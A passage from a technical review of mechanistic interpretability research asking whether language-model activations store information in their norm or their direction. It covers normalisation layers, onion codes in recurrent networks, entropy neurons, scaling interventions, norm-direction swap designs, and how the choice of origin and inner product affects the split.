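The results for OPT-1.3B, a Meta model that also uses LayerNorm, are a more serious problem for the proposed pathways. Its ratio of angular to radial damage was 32.7 at a displacement of 2, similar to Pythia's. But restoring attention recovered more of the radial damage (34.4 per cent) than of the angular damage (27.0 per cent), the reverse of Pythia's pattern. So the claim that rotation does more damage to the loss holds in both LayerNorm families, but the attention explanation holds only in Pythia.

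In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, even the loss result reversed. At a displacement of 2, radial perturbations did about five times as much damage as angular ones. Vardhan and Teja think the type of normalisation is the likely cause.

The mathematics doesn't support that explanation. LayerNorm and RMSNorm both remove the scale of their input, but LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that this subtraction deletes one fixed direction whatever the input, while RMSNorm deletes none. In a thousand dimensions, the change made by a random rotation has about a thousandth of its squared length along any one direction. Removing that thousandth can't turn a ratio of 20 or 30 into one-fifth.

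Other RMSNorm models also behave like Pythia. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) turned a state in Llama 3.1 8B towards a direction taken from the model's states during step-by-step reasoning, and measured the accuracy of its direct answers on 25 tasks. Turning it a quarter of the way gave 54 per cent accuracy, and turning it the whole way gave 85. Inserting the target state at half, twice or four times its norm kept accuracy between 83 and 84 per cent, but inserting it at a quarter of its norm lowered accuracy to 70. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern. The asymmetry makes sense because the outputs of later layers can easily change the direction of a state that is four times too short, but have less effect on one that is four times too long.

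The reversal in TinyLlama may instead come from its norms. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found norms in Pythia 5 to 20 times those in a Llama model. If states in TinyLlama had a norm of 1.5, a radial perturbation of 2 would multiply them by 2.33 or −0.33. The negative factor reverses the state, so half of the supposed rescalings would turn it by 180 degrees, while the matched rotation would turn it by only 84. Measuring TinyLlama's norms would test this explanation. Until someone does, one anomalous model is poor evidence that RMSNorm networks depend more on the norm.

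### The nearest thing to a replication

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports a related comparison in ten models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, all from families that use RMSNorm. Guda set aside the part of the state along the output direction of the predicted token, and the few directions along which the prompts differed most. The remainder still covers thousands of dimensions. One intervention randomly shuffled the remainder's coordinates and flipped their signs, which preserves its length, and the other halved its length.

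Scrambling the direction once at an early layer changed the next-token distribution by 2.846 nats of KL divergence on average, while halving the norm there changed it by 0.047. When the models generated longer answers, 6.1 per cent were identical to the originals after scrambling and 38.8 per cent after halving. Most of the changed answers were still coherent. Scrambling did more damage than halving in all ten models, both early in the network and about 70 per cent of the way up.

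The sixty-fold gap overstates the difference, because Guda didn't match the two interventions in size. A scrambled vector is nearly at right angles to the original, so scrambling moves the vector by about 1.41 times its original length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times that length. A rotation of about 29 degrees, rather than 90, would match the halving. If damage grew with the square of the distance, the difference in size would account for a factor of 8, leaving a ratio of about 7.5. That ratio is a guess, because damage doesn't always grow so smoothly.

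In GPT2-small, the damage from rotating an activation grows unevenly with the angle. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the last token's activation in an early layer in random directions, keeping its norm fixed. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations had no such plateau. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the same phenomenon as regions in the residual stream. A small change has little effect on the output unless it crosses a boundary between regions, in which case the effect can be large. These regions are absent in untrained networks, and their boundaries sharpen with training and model size.

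If Guda's models have similar plateaus, a matched rotation of 29 degrees might do almost no damage, and the extra damage from disturbing direction rather than norm could shrink much further at that size. In Pythia-410M, however, a displacement of 1, or a rotation of 2.9 degrees at each layer, raised the loss by 0.37 nats. The two findings are compatible because Vardhan and Teja rotated every position at eight layers, whereas Heimersheim and Mendel rotated one position once. Heimersheim and Mendel also used 0.5 nats of KL divergence as one of their thresholds for a clear effect, so they might have counted a change as large as Pythia's as part of a plateau.

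Heimersheim and Mendel also found that rotating an activation towards another real activation had a larger effect than rotating it in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference, which made Heimersheim less confident in this result but not in the plateaus.

### Equal distance and ordinary variation

Matching by distance treats a rotation and a rescaling as equally large if they move the state equally far, but the states produced by real text don't vary equally in direction and norm. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that, in three language models, an ordinary typing error rotated the state at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees on average and left the norm almost unchanged. The 14.4-degree rotation at a single layer of Pythia is small by comparison, while the matching change of 5 in the norm is half the width of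 the range of 15 to 25 that Vardhan and Teja give as typical.

A comparison that matched perturbations by ordinary variation would therefore use larger rotations for the same rescaling, and the gap in damage to the loss would probably be even larger. The gap in agreement accuracy could shrink or reverse, since angular perturbations of 15 already lower agreement accuracy by 22.1 points, more than the 20.4 points for radial perturbations of 5.

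## Can a network store information in magnitude, and which interventions would show it?

The correlation between a token's norm and its parse depth was too weak to show that transformers store grammar in the norm. But some networks do store information in magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a list of tokens, and found that the networks mark each token's position by the scale at which they store it. This scale is a feature magnitude. It can change while the norm of the whole state stays the same, so a test for information in the norm can miss it.

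### Onion representations

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single state vector after each. Csordás and colleagues used GRUs (gated recurrent units), which update the state by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is new content computed from the current token and the old state. The gate $z_t$ is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each coordinate the network overwrites. Each network read a list of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a start signal, and then had to repeat the list, so its state at the end of the list had to contain all the information needed to repeat it. Networks with 48 coordinates repeated 95 per cent of lists perfectly, and those with 128 or more made almost no errors.

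If features are directions, each position in the list should have its own subspace. To test this, the researchers searched for these subspaces with a version of distributed alignment search. They then replaced the contents of some subspaces with values from another list and checked whether the network produced exactly the intended mixture of the two lists. A second version looked for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both methods failed in the smallest networks.

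The way the gates close may explain how each network stores tokens. In a network with 1,024 coordinates, the gates for different coordinates close sharply at different positions, so each token is stored in its own coordinates. In a network with 64 coordinates, all the gates close gradually and together, so successive tokens are stored at smaller and smaller scales.

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model of this code, in which each token's scale is 0.4 times the previous token's. It stores the list "b, c, a" as $b + 0.4\,c + 0.16\,a$, where each letter stands for that token's vector. The output layer picks the token with the largest weight, which is b. The network then receives b as its next input and subtracts it, so c has the largest weight, and so on. They call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. If the scaling factor $\gamma$ (here 0.4) is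 below 0.5, the next token outweighs all later tokens combined, because $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is then less than 1.

To test the idea in the real networks, they replaced one token with another at a learned scale. To change the token at position $j$ from $x$ to $\hat x$, the intervention computes

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\hat x} - E_x), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^j + \beta j + b,$$

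where $E_x$ is a learned vector for token $x$, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned vectors that set the scale of each coordinate (the power and the products apply to each coordinate separately). The token vectors are the same at every position, so only the scale tells the network where the new token belongs. The table gives the success rates of the three interventions.

| Intervention | 48 coordinates | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
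|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a subspace for one position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap subspaces for pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Replace a token at a learned scale | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The evidence for a magnitude code is in the first two columns, where only the scale-based intervention works. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1 instead of learning them, success fell to 21 per cent, so the intervention depends on using the right scales.

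The intervention in the last column learns a separate scale for every coordinate, so it can approximate a network that closes different coordinates at different times. Csordás and colleagues explain its 94 per cent this way. The result is therefore not evidence that large networks also use an onion code.

The researchers also checked whether the subspace method failed in small networks merely because it is too weak. They trained networks that don't receive their own outputs while repeating the list and therefore can't peel off layers. In those with 64 coordinates, swapping subspaces for pairs of tokens worked 95 per cent of the time, and the scale-based intervention only 41 per cent. The subspace method can therefore find a linear code in a state of this size when there is one.

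Small networks may learn the onion code because it needs fewer directions. Giving every token at every position its own direction would take about 300 directions, while an onion code needs only 30. But the onion code gives access to the tokens only in order, and numerical precision limits the length of the list. In the toy model, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, less than a tenth of the gap between neighbouring numbers near 1 in the 16-bit format the researchers tried. The GRUs still learned the code in that format, perhaps because many coordinates hold redundant copies. The researchers didn't test transformers but suspect they could learn similar codes, since they also pack many features into a comparatively small residual stream.

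### Feature magnitude and the norm of the whole state

Let $a$ and $b$ be unit vectors at right angles, and compare the states $1\,a + 0.1\,b$ and $0.1\,a + 1\,b$. In an onion code, the first could mean "a, then b" and the second "b, then a". Both have a norm of $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$, so a probe that receives only the norm can't distinguish them, but their directions are 79 degrees apart. Dividing each state by its norm keeps the 10 to 1 ratio between the two features, so the information survives normalisation.

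A code in the norm of the whole state would behave in the opposite way. The states $a$ and $2a$ differ only in norm, so normalisation makes them identical. The table compares the two codes.

| Measurement or intervention | Whole-norm code: $a$ or $2a$ | Feature-magnitude code: $a + 0.1b$ or $0.1a + b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the norm alone | Separates the two states | Can't separate them |
| Probe on the normalised state | Can't separate them | Separates them |
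| Double the whole state | Turns $a$ into $2a$ | Leaves the ratio unchanged |
| Exchange the norms of the two states | Exchanges their information | Changes nothing |
| Add $0.9\,(b - a)$ | Gives a state outside the code | Turns the first state into the second |

The last row is a small example of the onion intervention. If we split the whole state into norm and direction, an onion code stores its information in the direction, even though Csordás and colleagues rightly describe it as a code in the magnitude of each token. Aparin and Gaintseva's norm-only probes scored close to chance, but that is no evidence against feature-magnitude codes.

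The norm can be informative in an onion code. In the toy model with orthogonal token vectors of length 1, "b, b" gives a state with norm 1.4, while "b, c" gives one with norm 1.08. A probe on the norm could detect the repetition, although the network doesn't store repetition as a separate fact.

The same reasoning applies to steering, so *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes magnitude as a mixing ratio. In its experiments, the effect of a steering vector levelled off at about the strength that matched the state's norm.

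### Entropy neurons

Some transformer components act through the size of a normalisation factor. The best-studied are entropy neurons, which are in the last MLP and control how confident the model's predictions are. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so higher entropy means lower confidence. Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly any direct effect on which token gets the highest logit.

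*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. The unembedding matrix turns the final state into logits, but a few directions in that state barely affect any logit. In GPT-2 Small, there are about 12 such directions out of 768. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this effective null space. Their output lengthens the state, so the final normalisation layer divides by a larger number and shrinks all the logits together.

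Suppose the part of the final state that affects the logits has length 20, and two tokens have logits of 10 and 5. If an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 15 in the null space, the norm rises to 25. This scales the logits by $20/25 = 0.8$, to 8 and 4. The odds for the first token fall from about 148:1 to about 55:1, but that token is still more probable.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons in GPT-2 Small and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the final normalisation free to change and once with it frozen. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the six entropy neurons, freezing the normalisation removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Across the last layer, the neurons that wrote most strongly into the null space also had the largest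 share of their effect pass through the normalisation factor. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

One neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to hedge the model's predictions. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is particularly active when the model repeats text. In one experiment, GPT-2 Small received 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, and the neuron's activation in the copy was limited to its average over the first 100 tokens. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. Disabling three induction heads, which are attention heads that detect and continue repeated text, reduced the neuron's activation almost to its level on the first 100 tokens. The neuron therefore responds to information from earlier layers and passes it on as a change in scale.

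The model's confidence depends on the share of the final state that lies in the null space, which is a property of the state's direction. The state's norm does not store confidence, since rescaling the state leaves the logits unchanged.

### Later research on entropy neurons

If the mechanism depends on normalisation, the neurons should stop working in a model without it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports this result for GPT-2 Medium. Mean-ablating each of its three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss of the original model but had no effect after retraining without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also less well calibrated and more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. However, the neurons also lost much of their effect in a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm, so removing normalisation was not the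 only cause. The researchers also suspect that the loss of these neurons doesn't fully explain the overconfidence.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons help a model resist false statements in its prompt. One prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. Phi-1.5 originally answered "English", but it answered "Japanese" after the researchers mean-ablated 12 entropy neurons. Such changes were rare. Among prompts on which the model had originally given neither the true nor the false answer, ablating entropy neurons led to the false answer in 2.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent for random sets of neurons. Among prompts it had answered correctly, ablating entropy neurons led to the false answer in 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent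 for random sets.

The normalisation factor probably can't explain these changes. Each answer was the model's most probable token, and multiplying all the logits by one positive factor doesn't change which is largest. In models with LayerNorm, rescaling can occasionally change the order, because the learned vector $\beta$ adds a constant to each logit that the factor doesn't multiply. But Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, which has no $\beta$, and ablation still led to the copied answer in 6.2 per cent of cases. The ablation must have changed that model's answers through small direct effects on particular logits. Repeating the experiment with frozen normalisation would show how much of the shift in the other models also comes from direct effects.

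Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have relatively small output weights, so the large weights seen in GPT-2 don't identify entropy neurons in every model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected for large weights and found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training (the further training that turns a language model into an assistant). It concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence. This conclusion is too strong if it rests only on the neurons' weights, because post-training could change how strongly earlier layers activate the same neurons.

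### Flipping answers by scaling

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, changed a model's answers by multiplying some of its vectors by scalars. Their intervention replaces a vector $h$ at a chosen layer and token position with

$$h' = (1 + \beta\alpha)\,h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number for that place and $\beta$ sets the strength for the whole model. They trained the scalars so that $\beta = 1$ would favour the right answer and $\beta = -1$ the wrong one. The training also penalised changes to the probabilities of other tokens, and encouraged most of the scalars to be close to zero.

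In one task, the model read a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany, and then had to name the capital. In the other, it had to name the recipient in a sentence about two people. The researchers compared scaling with trained steering vectors added at the same places. Across many training settings, the two methods achieved similar trade-offs between flipping the answer and leaving other tokens alone, but scaling needed far fewer parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, scaling used 912 parameters, one scalar for the state at each layer and position, while the steering vectors used 1,459,200.

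The methods sometimes differed in effectiveness. One comparison on the capitals task used a score that is 0 if the intervention always flips the answer and more negative the further the logits are from flipping. On new prompts, scaling scored −1.57 and the steering vectors scored −0.12. A version of scaling that computes each scalar from the direction of the vector it multiplies scored −0.30.

Whether this is a norm effect depends on which vectors the researchers scaled. In many of the experiments, they scaled the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs, which changes a feature's magnitude and therefore the direction of the residual stream. For example, suppose a block adds an output of norm 5 at right angles to a residual stream of norm 20. Doubling that output turns their sum by about 12.5 degrees and increases its norm from 20.6 to 22.4.

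Scaling the residual stream itself in GPT2-XL could still reverse the model's preference. This is closer to a pure norm effect. Scaling a state by a positive factor changes only how much later outputs change its direction, so the experiment suggests that a change in norm alone may be enough to flip an answer. But the method also allows negative factors, which reverse the state's direction. When $\alpha$ is greater than 1 or less than −1, one of the two settings of $\beta$ gives a negative factor. Repeating the experiment with only positive factors would settle whether changing the norm is enough.

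Stoehr and colleagues also fitted the steering vectors to the same prompt five times. The learned directions differed from run to run, but the pattern of norm changes across layers and positions was more consistent. The vectors have over a million free parameters, so many different directions can probably produce the same answer, and a learned direction may reveal little about the model.

Successful scaling shows that a magnitude can control the answer, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily stores the answer there, because the learned scalars may be unlike any variation between real inputs.

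### Swapping norm and direction between two runs

A more direct test uses magnitudes that the network itself produces. We run the network on two inputs, A and B, and record the states $h_A = r_A u_A$ and $h_B = r_B u_B$ at the same layer and token position. We then combine each norm $r$ with each direction $u$, insert each of the four combinations into run A in place of $h_A$, and measure the output $y$. The table gives an invented example, in which $y$ is the logit of B's answer minus the logit of A's answer.

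| | Direction from A | Direction from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm from A** | −4 | 3 |
| **Norm from B** | −3 | 6 |

Let the first subscript of $y$ name the source of the norm and the second the source of the direction. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{norm effect} &= \tfrac12\big[(y_{BA} - y_{AA}) + (y_{BB} - y_{AB})\big] = \tfrac12(1 + 3) = 2\\
\text{direction effect} &= \tfrac12\big[(y_{AB} - y_{AA}) + (y_{BB} - y_{BA})\big] = \tfrac12(7 + 9) = 8\\
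\text{interaction} &= (y_{BB} - y_{AB}) - (y_{BA} - y_{AA}) = 3 - 1 = 2
\end{aligned}$$

The two main effects add up to 10, the full effect of copying B's state into run A, and direction accounts for 8 of the 10. The interaction of 2 means that switching to B's norm raises the output by 2 more when the direction also comes from B. An experiment that swapped only the norm would have found an effect of 1 and missed the interaction.

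Two of the four combinations provide checks. Inserting $r_A u_A$ should leave run A unchanged, and inserting $r_B u_B$ is ordinary activation patching. The norm effect of a swap at the final state should be zero, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. The researcher should also repeat the test with run B as the recipient, because the rest of the run may affect the result.

A small norm effect is informative only if the two norms differ. In most Llama and Qwen models, norms at the last prompt token are too similar for the test to be very informative. The test needs pairs whose norms differ clearly, but not so much that the combined state is off-distribution.

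A large norm effect doesn't prove that the norm stores the answer. The norm is a single number, so any donor with the same norm as B would have exactly the same effect, whatever its answer. To show that the norm carries the answer, a researcher would need to test many donors and find that their norms consistently push the output towards their own answers. A code that stores information in the magnitudes of individual features is part of the direction, so the swap would count its effect as entirely a direction effect. Finding such a code requires changing the scale of individual features, as the onion intervention does.

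Nobody seems to have published the full four-way swap for the norm and direction of activations, but some experiments come close. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) applies the swap to weights. In small networks learning modular arithmetic, it combined the norm of one training run's weights with the direction of another's, then continued training. In all 40 combinations, the final network used a circuit like that of the run that supplied the direction. Keeping the direction and averaging the two norms made almost no difference. This is strong evidence about these weights, but it doesn't carry over to activations. Continued training can also correct an unsuitable norm, while a single patched run can't.

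*Beyond the Readout* (2026) recombines parts of activations, though the parts are subspaces rather than norm and direction. It takes one part from a donor with one number and a second part from a donor with another, so a successful swap should produce a number with the tens digit of the first and the units digit of the second. The tens digit followed the first part in 83.9 per cent of trials, and the units digit followed the second in 57.7 per cent, where chance would give 10 per cent. If a norm stored a value, swapping it should produce a similarly predictable hybrid, not just damage the output.

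Shih and colleagues tested three of the four cells in a similar table of perturbation size and direction. In Qwen, enlarging the natural change between two prompts to the length of the steering vector raised the score from 0.014 to 0.612. They didn't test the fourth cell, a random direction at the natural size, so we can't calculate the interaction between size and direction. It is likely to be large, because a random change that small would probably do almost nothing.

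### Why decodable information need not be used

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from a state, and the network uses it if changing it changes the output in the expected way. Decodable information often goes unused. A network may compute a quantity for one purpose and leave a trace that no later component uses, or a probe may rely on something that merely correlates with what the network uses. Information in the norm is especially likely to be decodable but unused, because a probe on the raw state has access to the norm but a component behind a normalisation layer does not.

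Two directions can also separate classes equally well but have different effects when used for steering. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe fitted to states before normalisation separated two classes with 88.9 per cent accuracy, and a probe fitted to normalised states did so with 89.4 per cent. The cosine between their directions was only 0.49, and steering along the first had half the effect of steering along the second.

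*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a larger gap in Qwen2.5 models. Probes recovered information about cause and effect with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53 per cent of the time. Resetting the state's projection on a single direction, which is a feature-magnitude edit, wasn't enough to correct the answers, but copying in the whole state from a matched prompt corrected 57 per cent of the wrong ones. The answers must therefore depend on parts of the state outside that direction.

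The tokens whose information affects the output can also change with depth. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Patching the state of one extra object changed the count from 1 to 2 only in early layers, while patching the summary token, which the model uses to produce its answer, changed it only in the final layers.

A good test of whether a network uses a piece of information therefore checks that the intervention transfers the intended change and no other. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) used a task with three input variables and patched one route through a transformer with vectors from another input, the donor. The answer moved towards the donor's when the donor differed in the variable under test, but not when it differed in either of the other two. On average, the patched models gave exactly the donor's answer in 68 per cent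 of cases. A norm swap would have to pass the same test to show that the norm carried a particular variable.

Conversely, a network can use information that ordinary probes fail to find. In the GRUs with 64 coordinates, a linear probe recovered the whole list from the final state 1 per cent of the time, and a small neural network did so 4 per cent of the time. The GRUs repeated 97 per cent of the lists from the same state. Csordás and colleagues built a probe that removes each token at its learned scale before reading the next, and it also recovered 97 per cent of the lists.

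## Is the split between norm and direction well defined?

Nearly all experiments so far measure an activation's length from the zero vector and weight every coordinate equally, but neither choice is mathematically necessary. Measuring from the average activation, or giving less weight to a few very large coordinates, can change how the difference between the same two activations splits into norm and direction. The transformer's normalisation layers are a good reason to measure the norm in the usual way, but they don't determine how large a change in direction is.

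### Measuring from zero or from the mean

Suppose a model's activations have a mean of (10, 0). The states (11, 0) and (9, 0) point in the same direction from zero and differ only in norm. After subtracting the mean, they become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which have equal norms and point in opposite directions. Rotating the state (10, 1) to (10.05, 0) preserves its norm measured from zero, but reduces its distance to the mean from 1 to 0.05.

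Real activations have a large mean. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's activations at a middle layer separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up the tokens that best matched each average. Seven of the top eight tokens were the same for all three, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtracting the overall mean, the fantasy average matched "Elven" and "enchantment", and the science fiction average matched "interstellar" and "asteroids". ojorgensen calls this evidence anecdotal.

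Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that the cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen tokens averaged 0.885 in the final layer of GPT-2. If the states have similar norms, about 94 per cent of a typical state's length lies along their common mean. Such a state with norm 20 has a shared part of length 18.8 and an individual part of length 6.8. Adding a random vector of length 5 changes the state's direction by about 14 degrees measured from the origin, but by about 36 degrees measured from the mean.

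A large mean also affects comparisons between rotation and rescaling. Multiplying the same state by 1.25 also moves it a distance of 5, but changes its individual part, which distinguishes this token from others, by only 1.7. A random rotation that moves the state equally far changes that part about three times as much, because nearly all of the movement is in directions other than the mean. This could contribute to the greater damage from rotation that Vardhan and Teja found in Pythia. Measuring the mean of Pythia's activations at the same layers would show how much it contributes.

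ojorgensen guesses that the mean is large because it lets the strength of a feature survive normalisation. The states (0, 0.5) and (0, 5) become identical when a normalisation layer divides them by their scale. With an offset of 10 in the first coordinate they are (10, 0.5) and (10, 5), which point 3 and 27 degrees away from the offset. What looks like a difference in magnitude from the mean is then a difference in direction from zero, as in other feature-magnitude codes. Nobody seems to have tested whether networks learn the offset for this reason.

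LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, but it averages the numbers within one activation rather than averaging activations over many inputs. For (11, 0) that mean is 5.5, and subtracting it leaves (5.5, −5.5). For (9, 0) it is 4.5, which leaves (4.5, −4.5). Dividing by the scale turns both into (1, −1), so the next component receives the same input in both cases. For that component, the two states differ only in norm, whichever origin the researcher chooses.

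RMSNorm divides by the norm measured from zero, but the component that receives the result may compute relative to the mean. After RMSNorm, (10, 1) and (10, −1) are still only 11 degrees apart, yet a neuron that reads the second coordinate could be active on one and inactive on the other. A component's biases can also place a neuron's threshold near the component's average input. A researcher who wants to find features therefore has good reason to subtract the mean first.

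### A few coordinates can dominate every angle

The vectors (100, 3, 4) and (100, 4, 3) are 0.8 degrees apart. Without the first coordinate, they are 16 degrees apart. If the first coordinate is the same for every input, the larger angle better describes how the inputs differ.

Timkey and van Schijndel found coordinates like this, which they call rogue dimensions, in all four of the older transformers they tested. In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The other 767 coordinates have a combined length of about 21, so the norm of the state almost equals the size of that one coordinate. Turning such a state by 14 degrees in a random direction would add noise of length 44 to the other 767 coordinates, about twice their combined length.

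When Timkey and van Schijndel removed that coordinate, the new cosines between tokens explained only 2.8 per cent of the variance in the original ones. But the coordinates that dominated the cosines did not dominate the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting each coordinate to zero through the normalisation layers' learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In GPT-2, which normalises before each component, this deletes the coordinate only after the division, so the test would miss any effect a large coordinate has by increasing the divisor.

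Newer models have extreme values at particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 or more times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-13B, these occur only at the first token, in two fixed coordinates, with averages of −1,277.5 and −787.8. Together, these two coordinates have a norm of about 1,500. The median magnitude is about 0.4, so if the other 5,118 coordinates followed a normal distribution, their combined norm would be only about 42. Very few coordinates therefore account for the unusually large norms of first-token states in Llama models.

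Zeroing the two numbers at the layer where they first appear raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their averages left perplexity at 4.88, and zeroing an equal number of median-sized values did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as constant biases. The experiment doesn't show whether the network depends on the norm or the direction of this state, because zeroing the two numbers probably changes both, shortening the state by about 97 per cent and turning it by nearly 90 degrees.

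Timkey and van Schijndel reduce the influence of large coordinates by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines then agree better with human judgements of word similarity. The standardization changes both the origin and the inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles.

The choice of inner product affects which rotations preserve the norm, but not what counts as a pure change of norm. Doubling a state doubles its length and leaves its direction unchanged under any inner product. Moving from (3, 4) to (5, 0), however, keeps the length at 5 only under some inner products, including the ordinary one. If the second coordinate is doubled when computing length, the same move reduces the length from 8.5 to 5, or by 41 per cent.

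### An inner product based on meaning

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training doesn't single out an inner product. Let $z$ be the final state after normalisation, and let $w_y$ be the output vector of word $y$, so that the word's logit is $z \cdot w_y$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(A^{-\top} z)\cdot(A\,w_y) = z \cdot w_y .$$

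The matrix changes lengths and angles but not the logits, and training depends only on the probabilities computed from the logits. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the usual inner product for describing what these vectors mean.

Park and colleagues choose one by requiring that concepts that can vary freely be orthogonal. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Under further assumptions, this leads to the inner product

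$$\langle w, w'\rangle_C = w^\top C^{-1} w',$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. The requirement still leaves as many free numbers as there are coordinates, and Park and colleagues have no principle for setting them, so they take the simplest option.

The corresponding length of the final state is $\sqrt{z^\top C z}$, the standard deviation of the logits over the vocabulary, which is a natural measure of how strongly the state favours some words over others. It would be a poor measure for the residual stream before normalisation, because it would assign almost no length to the output of entropy neurons, which work by increasing the state's Euclidean norm.

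The evidence for the new inner product is also disputed. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) report that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Vectors in many dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ can make them more so. Orthogonality between unrelated concepts is therefore weak evidence that the new inner product is the right one.

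### What would it take to change only the norm?

The claim that the norm affects the output is a causal claim. On the interventionist account, which James Woodward and Judea Pearl helped develop, $X$ is a cause of $Y$ if a suitable intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a suitable intervention as "surgical", meaning that any change in $Y$ comes about only through $X$. In its example, giving patients a drug that does nothing itself is not surgical, because it helps them recover through a placebo effect.

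Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it directly changes other relevant variables along with its target. Zero-ablating an attention head is fat-handed if the target is the head's content, because it also changes the norm. Frozen normalisation prevents that change from affecting the divisors.

Sometimes the definitions of the variables make a surgical intervention impossible. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* describes an argument by Baumgartner and Casini that nobody can independently manipulate a part and the whole containing it. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* uses fat-handed interventions to explain the relation between a mechanism and its parts without treating that relation as causal.

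The norm and the magnitude of a single feature are related in the same way. If $p$ is the projection of a state on a feature's direction and $q$ is the length of everything else, then

$$r^2 = p^2 + q^2 .$$

A state with norm $r = 20$ and projection $p = 4$ has an orthogonal component of size $q = 19.6$. Raising the projection to 12 by addition keeps $q$ fixed and raises the norm to 23.0, while doing so by rotation keeps the norm fixed and reduces $q$ to 16. No edit can change the size of $p$ and leave both $q$ and $r$ as they were. The dispute between additive and norm-preserving steering is partly about whether to accept a change in $r$ or a change in $q$.

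A similar argument can be made against intervening on the norm itself. Blanchard (2023) describes Baumgartner's argument that if mental properties are distinct from the physical properties that realise them, an intervention on a mental property would have to hold the physical ones fixed, which is impossible. It is also impossible to change an activation's norm while holding all its coordinates fixed. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments make mistaken assumptions about what an experimenter should hold fixed.

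When intervening on the norm, it is sensible to hold the direction fixed. This is always mathematically possible, because a vector in any direction can have any positive length. Rescaling an activation by a positive factor is therefore a clean intervention on its norm, measured from zero, by the interventionist standard.

The split still depends on the choice of origin. If the mean is (10, 0) and the state is (10, 5), doubling the state's distance from zero gives (20, 10), while doubling its distance from the mean gives (10, 10). Measured from zero, the second edit turns the state by about 18 degrees. Two researchers could make these two edits and both report that they had changed only the norm.

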